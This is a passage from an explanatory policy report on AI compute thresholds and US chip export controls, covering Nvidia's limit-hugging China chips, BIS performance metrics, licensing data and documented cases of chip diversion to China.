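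A model just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations can wrongly suggest that its developer stayed below the line on purpose. Llama-3 70B is just under it, but Meta released the model in 2024, before the EU's duties applied, as part of a family that also included a model with 405 billion parameters. If Meta trained that larger model on a similar 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the company was evidently willing to cross the line.

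Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models bunch just below any compute threshold, and there is no well-documented public case of a developer staying below one to avoid its duties. Because developers disclose so little about their training compute, this lack of findings is only weak evidence that avoidance is rare. A change in the EU threshold would allow a much better test. If developers are avoiding the current threshold of 10^25, their models should start to bunch below the new one, as Japanese cars did at the new weight steps.

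## How did chip export rules set performance thresholds, and how did chip makers respond?

Chip makers publish the speed of their products, while outsiders can only estimate the training compute of most AI models, so it is much easier to see how chip makers respond to a threshold than how AI developers do. Since 2022 Nvidia has openly sold several chips designed to fall just below US export limits, and BIS has changed the limits in response.

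### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, outside the ordinary reach of US law. The *foreign direct product rule* extends US export controls to these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explains that a foreign-made chip above the performance limits needs a licence if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also needs one if the plant that made it, or a major part of that plant, is a product of such technology. Advanced foundries all depend on American equipment and design software, so in practice the rule covers almost every advanced chip.

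Chip export rules would be hard to enforce if there were hundreds of foundries. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in mid-2025, compared with about 7% for Samsung in second place. TSMC's share of the most advanced work is even higher. ASML remains the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%.

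Chip design is becoming less concentrated because Google, Amazon and others now design their own AI chips. This weakens Nvidia's position more than it weakens the controls, since these companies mostly rely on TSMC and the same three memory makers. The main way around the chokepoint is China's own industry. Huawei designs AI chips, and the foundry SMIC makes them without extreme ultraviolet machines. In 2025, BIS still considered it "extremely challenging" to exceed the 2022 limits without American technology.

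### Measuring a chip's speed

BIS measures speed as *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, but the bit length is twice as large, so its TPP is the same. If the formats do give different results, the highest one counts, so a chip maker can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different format. TPP gives more weight to operations on longer numbers, while the EU counts all operations equally. BIS ignores the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros.

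TPP measures a chip's peak processing speed, assuming no delays in getting data. It doesn't include how fast the chip can read its memory or exchange data with other chips, both of which greatly affect its performance in practice.

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule used nearly the same calculation, though BIS adopted the name TPP later. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and could exchange 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule only just covered it.

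A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips in a training cluster must constantly exchange partial results. The rules included a limit on link speed because a fast chip with a slow link should be less useful for this work. But a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both processing speed and link speed, so its maker could keep the chip's full processing speed and slow only the link.

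Nvidia did this within about a month by introducing the A800, an A100 with a 400-gigabyte-per-second link. In 2023 it added the H800, which had the same link speed and the full TPP of an H100, more than three times the TPP limit.

A hypothetical example shows why the slower link did little to prevent training. Suppose an H100 calculates for 90 milliseconds in each training step, then waits 10 milliseconds for data from other chips. The H800's link is 2.25 times slower, so the wait grows to 22.5 milliseconds and the step takes 12.5% longer. Engineers can recover part of that loss by having the chip calculate while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek described such methods in its technical report on V3, a model it trained on 2,048 H800s.

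BIS later wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, so it restricted them too.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on links. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. For slower data-centre chips, BIS added a second measure:

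performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The area covers only silicon made with modern transistors. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a chip. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but also a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. To lower the density, a company has to use more silicon for the same performance, which is expensive.

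The density at which the controls began depended on a chip's TPP:

| TPP of a data-centre chip | Density at which controls began |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | Any density |

Exporters could sell some chips in the middle bands after notifying BIS and waiting for its response, without a full licence.

Nvidia then introduced the H20, which uses a chip the size of the H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit would have fallen to 1.6, which a chip of this size would have far exceeded. The H20 was therefore within about 1.3% of the fastest chip of that size that Nvidia could freely sell to China.

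The next table compares Nvidia's published figures with the limits in force.

| Chip | Limits in force | Chip's values | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022: 4,800 TPP and 600 GB/s link | 4,992 and 600 | Yes |
| H100 | 2022: the same | 15,832 and 900 | Yes |
| A800 | 2022: the same | 4,992 and 400 | No |
| H800 | 2022: the same | 15,832 and 400 | No |
| A800 | 2023: 4,800 TPP at any density | 4,992 | Yes |
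| H800 | 2023: 4,800 TPP at any density | 15,832 | Yes |
| H20 | 2023: density of 3.2 for its TPP band | 2,368 TPP, density 2.9 | No, until April 2025 |

Consumer products followed the same pattern. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, had a TPP of about 5,285 and so needed a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt from the density test if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

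### What TPP leaves out

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is much slower at pre-training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, while 10,000 H20s would need about 195 days. But the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350. It also has the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second, because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed.

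Memory speed matters most when a finished model writes text, since the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. The most tokens per second that each chip can write for a single user are therefore

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48

The H20 is about a fifth faster at this task despite having less than a sixth of the TPP.

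The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for every user, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, which caps the H20 at roughly 2,100 tokens per second across all users and the H100 at 14,100. By this calculation, the H20 is ahead with up to about 44 simultaneous users. The real figure depends on the length of the conversations, because the chip must also read a separate stored record of each one, and this extra reading favours fast memory.

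TPP was a reasonable proxy for a chip's usefulness in pre-training, but it can badly understate usefulness for inference, as it did with the H20. This mattered more after the reasoning models of late 2024, which write much more text per answer and generate many attempts at each problem during training. BIS recognised the importance of memory in December 2024, when it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, but a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it attached.

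In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed it by letter and did not publish a new threshold. It cited the risk that the chips would be used in Chinese supercomputers.

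### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Nine months later, the United States made it possible to sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to China. Its TPP equals the H100's and is almost seven times the H20's, and it reads memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. President Trump had agreed to its sale in late 2025, under a plan that included a 25% fee for the government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

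Exporters still need a licence under the January 2026 rule, but BIS now reviews some applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, is just inside both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security attaches several conditions to these applications:

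- Total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before export.
- The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.
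- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, including users elsewhere whose parent companies are based there.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity, so BIS does not have to rely on the exporter's description. But the laboratory cannot verify who uses the chip after delivery. For that, BIS depends on the Chinese buyer's own KYC procedures, and the buyer may have little reason to turn customers away.

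The rule also makes it harder to profit from designing a chip to fall just within the performance limit. A qualifying chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch. The volume cap also discourages models made only for China. If Nvidia sold 600,000 units of a model for use in the United States, it could send at most 300,000 to China, but a model with no American sales would have a quota of zero. The H20 could not have qualified under these terms when it was new.

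The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes refusal for shipments from other countries, and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. A Chinese company may therefore get permission for H200s more easily at home than abroad.

### What the licensing data show

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The records show that BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about 26% of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

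If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s running at 40% utilisation in one cluster, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. But few of the approved chips appear to have arrived. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The volume cap would also limit deliveries, because Nvidia and AMD could ship all 879,000 only if they had together shipped at least 1.76 million of the same models for use in the United States.

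All four companies are now on a Pentagon list of businesses that it links to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by Outlook India, called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30% of the approved chips, and he questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. The criticism is weaker for three of the companies, because Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew that version of the list, and named them again in June.

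A case-by-case policy also depends on how carefully officials examine each case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. The Commerce Department defends the process by pointing to the security requirements in the January rule. The published totals can't settle the dispute because they don't show how thoroughly anyone checked the buyers.

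### What foundries must presume

Nvidia publishes accurate specifications for its chips, but a smaller designer might lie to a foundry by describing an AI chip for a barred buyer as an ordinary processor. This became a pressing concern in October 2024, when analysts found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor.

Before 2025, BIS had warned foundries that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was likely to need a licence, whatever the customer claimed. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm package it into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes prevented the foundry from studying the design, and even with the design file, the foundry could struggle to judge the chip's performance.

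The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that any chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and so needs a licence, unless they can show otherwise. They can do so in three ways:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
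- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list makes a similar attestation.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes the transistor count in the foundry's attestation as "aggregated approximated". The foundry can estimate it from the area of each piece of silicon and the typical number of transistors per square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre chip has about 20 billion and passes. The rule counts transistors across the finished product so that two such chips in one package, with 40 billion between them, fail. To allow for technical progress, BIS set the limit for products without high-bandwidth memory to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

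Transistor count is a proxy for TPP, which is a proxy for usefulness in AI. BIS chose it because foundries and packaging firms can verify it from their own work, as fuel wholesalers can with diesel tax. But the count is a poor guide to what a chip does. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion. The lists of trusted designers keep such products from being held up, but they favour established companies over new ones.

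Authorised status was open to designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States, if they had no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. They also had to give the foundry information about their chips, which the foundry passed on to BIS. Since April 2026, designers have had to apply for full approval to keep this status, and they lose it 180 days after applying.

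The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened these rules in November, leaving fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the change affects foundries and packagers that handle chips from designers without approved or authorised status, and that the location of the designer's ultimate parent also matters. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, the Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026) says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries, and reports concern that Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms will suffer.

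The rules can also hurt honest designers. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli companies can't qualify as authorised designers, so any without full approval face immediate disruption. A location test is easy to apply and catches some shell companies, but it also excludes genuine Israeli start-ups.

### Is designing to the limit evasion?

Nvidia broke no law when it sold the A800, H800 and H20, and it did not hide their specifications. Its defenders can argue that a company complies with a published limit when it sells a chip below it. They can also argue that the sales pay for research in the United States and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. On this view, Chinese buyers who can't get an H20 will turn to Huawei, whose chips will then improve faster because it has more customers and revenue.

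Critics reply that the limits existed to deny China a capability, and that Nvidia looked for the easiest way to keep supplying that capability. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit and it still enabled AI work in China, she would put export controls on the new chip the next day.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, namely whether designing to the limit is lawful and whether the rule works. Designing to the limit is lawful, and calling it evasion confuses it with smuggling or false declarations, which better inspections can catch. But the H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the 2022 rule achieved little against it. The H20 was a more mixed case, much worse than the H100 for pre-training but slightly better for some inference. BIS could have prevented either outcome only by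 choosing a better measure.

### The cost of changing the rules

BIS took about a year to close the gap that allowed A800 sales, and the H20 was on sale for more than a year before the April 2025 letter. Chinese companies could buy large numbers of chips during both periods and keep them after the rules changed. Faster rule changes would have left less time for these sales. The prospect of a quick change also makes it riskier to develop a special chip for China, since the maker may not be able to sell it for long.

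Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge on the H20 in the quarter when the licence requirement began, for unsold chips and supplies it had already agreed to buy. The US government later let it resume some sales, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Buyers who expect further restrictions also have reason to stockpile or move to domestic suppliers that Washington can't cut off.

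Frequent changes also burden companies that never tried to get around the rules. The January 2025 foundry rule took effect on the day it was published and gave companies 15 days to comply with its new requirements. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to correct the rule's entry for controlled chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised the industry's questions about the foundry provisions with BIS in *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), dated 14 March, six weeks after companies had to comply. In November 2026, companies saw the official text three days before it took effect.

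Policy has also changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster say that companies were meanwhile unsure which parts still applied. Such reversals are harder to justify than updates that close a known gap, because they create the same uncertainty without making the measure more accurate. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November rule left the technical limits for chips unchanged. The published licence thresholds therefore still don't include memory bandwidth.

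## How do controlled chips reach barred buyers, and why do sellers' checks miss it?

Nvidia openly sold the H800 and H20 to Chinese customers. Chips above the limits can reach those customers only with a licence or through *diversion*, the delivery of a controlled good to a user or country other than the one declared. Diversion is illegal, so the people involved hide it, and nobody knows its full extent.

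Investigators describe three patterns, which often occur together. One is resale through a third country, where a local company imports the chips before somebody sends them on. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, for example, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand. Another is the false end user, a buyer that claims it will run the chips in its own data centre but has ordered them for somebody else.

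The remaining pattern is layered ownership, where a blacklist names a company but may not name its subsidiaries. The New York Times found that Aivres, a California server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to Asia Times. Aivres belongs to China's Inspur Group, which Washington blacklisted in 2023 without listing Aivres. Chinese companies including ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly used the servers. That use was generally lawful at the time if the servers stayed in data centres outside China, so the exports alone do not prove diversion.

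### Counting chips in public records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, reported in September 2026 that universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It based that count on Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

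An earlier fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), describes a state-owned telecommunications institute that awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Buyers often included such chips in large orders for many products, which makes the chips harder for US regulators to spot.

These contracts do not show when the chips entered China. Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s there until October 2022 and A800s until late 2023, so some of the chips may be old stock. But C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate diversion. The totals include only chips named in a document, and the procurement count covers about six months and one type of buyer. China's large private technology companies don't generally publish their purchase contracts.

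### Estimating the chips that nobody counted

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to estimate the total compute smuggled into China. It measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, so a chip with twice the 8-bit speed of an H100 counts as two. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

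Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. One begins with public allegations that chips were diverted or had gone missing, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly,

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share of it that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged compute: the sale of servers to a Southeast Asian company described below (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (about 111,000). Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers in the first case reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Taking the middle of each range and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then reduces this to 153,000 because it assumes that only about 80% of what is reported is accurate.

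The result then depends mostly on how much smuggling comes to light:

| Share that comes to light | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's own figure from this method is lower, at 530,000, because it ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from across each range. It uses a median detection rate of 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found rates of 25% and 33%, but the rate for chip smuggling could easily be different.

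The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists have interviewed some of these sellers, who can operate fairly openly because reselling the chips is not illegal in China. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds some chips for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

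The two medians are close, but the methods are not fully independent because they share some cases and rely heavily on the same few news investigations. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk also fall within Epoch AI's range, but ChinaTalk built on the Center's estimate, and Epoch AI took part of its grey-market model from the Center.

The next table shows how far apart the C4ADS and Epoch AI figures are.

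| Figure | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, procurement records | Chips named in universities' and institutes' records over about six months | 56 chips |
| C4ADS, trade data | Identified shipments, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments |
| Epoch AI, allegations | Chips that prosecutors or journalists report as diverted or missing | About 157,000 chips |
| Epoch AI, estimate | All smuggling to the end of 2025, including undetected cases | About 466,000 chips |

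Most of the difference comes from what each group set out to measure. C4ADS counted cases it could document individually, while Epoch AI added large criminal cases and an allowance for undiscovered smuggling. The criminal cases explain more of the gap than the allowance does. In the server case alone, prosecutors allege that $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks, about 38 times the value of the 50 shipments. C4ADS provides firm evidence that restricted chips still reach Chinese institutions, but its totals are a poor guide to the scale. Epoch AI's estimate makes a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

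### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

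The Department of Justice makes the following allegations in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and Company-1 had them repackaged and sent to China without a licence.

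The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but the only value it gives for those servers is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. When Supermicro audited the buyer's warehouses in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly displayed thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that were already in China. They allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce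 Department inspection in December.

If the allegations are true, the seller's checks failed mainly because a senior executive who wanted the sales could interfere with them. Better customer-screening software would not have solved that. The government's inspection also came about seven months after the $510 million of servers had left.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1 or its country. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Supermicro or OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, Reuters via AsiaOne).

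### Orders larger than the power supply

Servers need electricity, so a seller can compare an order with the power available to the buyer. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1's purchases contained about 80,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At that rate, 80,000 would draw about 100 megawatts, and many of the chips were newer models that use more power.

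Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked data-centre space on this scale, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new site of that size would have been news. Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI policy at the State Department, said he never got a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving customers in China.

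Nvidia rejects this criticism. Its spokesperson, quoted by Engadget, said a young company's plans to expand in a friendly country were good for the United States, not a warning sign. Nvidia argues that start-ups can borrow against its servers to pay for data-centre space, so a buyer may reasonably order chips before it has anywhere to put them. It also says it follows the law as written, and nobody has accused it of helping smugglers.

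The financing argument explains why a young company might place a large first order. It is less convincing for a buyer that kept ordering for more than a year, since the seller could have asked what happened to the earlier deliveries. Supermicro's compliance staff apparently did ask, and allegedly received forged leases. A seller would have had to confirm the space with the landlord or the electricity company to discover the forgery. Nvidia was one step further from the buyer, because Supermicro sold the finished servers.

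Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. This premium suggests that, at least up to 2025, Chinese buyers still needed to smuggle Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia says Huawei's progress has removed that need.

### What a seller gains and risks

Until November 2026, sellers did not need a licence to send these chips to ordinary customers in Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore. Their liability therefore depended largely on whether they knew the chips would go on to China. US export rules define knowledge broadly enough to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to look at the facts. But they still need evidence of what people inside the company understood at the time.

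An invented example shows how this affects the decision to sell. Suppose an order is worth $100 million and would earn the seller $30 million in profit. There is a 30% chance that the buyer will divert the chips, a 25% chance that officials will discover a diversion, and then a 20% chance that they can prove the seller knew. The fine is twice the value of the sale, which is the usual legal maximum for a large transaction. The expected fine is

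0.30 × 0.25 × 0.20 × $200 million = $3 million

The seller's expected profit from the sale is ten times its expected fine. If officials did not have to prove knowledge, the expected fine would be $15 million, still only half the profit.

A seller can make its position worse by checking more carefully. If it finds clear signs of diversion, it must either give up $30 million or go ahead with the sale despite a record that makes the fine much more likely. A seller that asks fewer questions risks an accusation of wilful blindness, but wilful blindness is harder to prove than an ignored warning in a compliance file.

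The example leaves out prison sentences, damage to reputation and the possible loss of export rights, any of which could matter more to a large company than a fine. These risks may not deter individual employees, who may earn more or win promotion by making sales. The charges in the server case carry up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors say that risk did not stop a co-founder.

In Takáts's model, a bank earns little from any one depositor and reports too much when fines are high. A chip seller has reason to refuse too few customers, because each refusal can lose it a very large sale.

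Sellers also lose track of chips after delivery. Nvidia may sell a chip to a server maker, which sells the server to a distributor, which sells it to a data centre. Each firm knows its own customer but not necessarily the next one. Nvidia still has influence over this chain because every firm in it depends on its chips. On 26 November 2026, ten days after BIS announced new licence requirements for the region, Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to suspend deliveries there. Nvidia can evidently stop sales it does not make itself when it has a strong enough reason.

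### A small enforcement agency

The risk of being caught depends on BIS, which has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, to enforce controls on all kinds of goods. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays these figures from The Atlantic, which also reported that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary. The department acknowledged temporary assignments, citing threats against him, and said it had increased the number of agents, but gave no figures. Former officials quoted by CBS News estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left the department in 18 months.

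Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle (Mondaq, *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). The bureau has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million the year before (Mondaq, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). If Congress approves the request, the money would pay for 290 more agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65 (Mondaq, *More Guards, No Guides*).

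Penalties have risen much faster than staff. BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and Kessler said the 2026 total had already doubled by July. But none of the recent settlements that Mondaq lists involves AI chips. The largest, $252 million from Applied Materials, concerned chipmaking equipment, and the others concerned design software, microelectronics and car software. Higher fines should still worry chip sellers, although in the example above even a doubled fine would cost the seller only $6 million on average. A better chance of discovering diversion would help as much as a higher fine, and the discoveries would also show where the chips went.

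Sellers may also be getting less help. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that government training and outreach to companies have slowed while penalties have increased.

### Megaspeed and the trade blacklist

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the *Entity List*, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any goods covered by US export controls, and BIS will deny applications by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025.

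Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the government's timeline. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in Singapore that June. Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the chip licences for China, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and asks whether Nvidia's ban covered its subsidiaries. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce has addressed neither point.

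The suspicion that Megaspeed's chips went to China rests largely on a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's checks found equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or awaiting installation. Tom's Hardware reported that US inspectors who visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 found servers still in sealed crates. Officials took this as a sign of possible diversion, though it also shows that chips can be uninstalled without having left the country.

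Megaspeed's finances show how hard it can be to tell who controls a buyer. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, is one of the blacklisted companies. The Financial Times found that Apex lent money in 2024 to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security. A seller that asked only who owned Megaspeed's shares would not have learned about the loan. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex has never diverted restricted chips (Reuters, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

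Experts disagree about how much the listing will change. McGuire argues that it will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because Commerce left out a clause that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. But the Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says the foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. On that view, the missing clause matters mainly for chips below the performance limits.

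An Entity List decision does not require proof of a crime. The US government has announced no charges against Megaspeed and has published no evidence that any of the company's chips reached China.

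## What can a cloud provider see, and what could it be asked to enforce?

A compute provider keeps its chips in a data centre and rents them out by the hour, so it can end a rental as soon as it finds a problem. A chip seller loses track of its chips after delivery, and nobody can recall them once they are exported. Egan and Heim (2023) use this contrast in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* to argue against a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds.

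### Four roles for a compute provider

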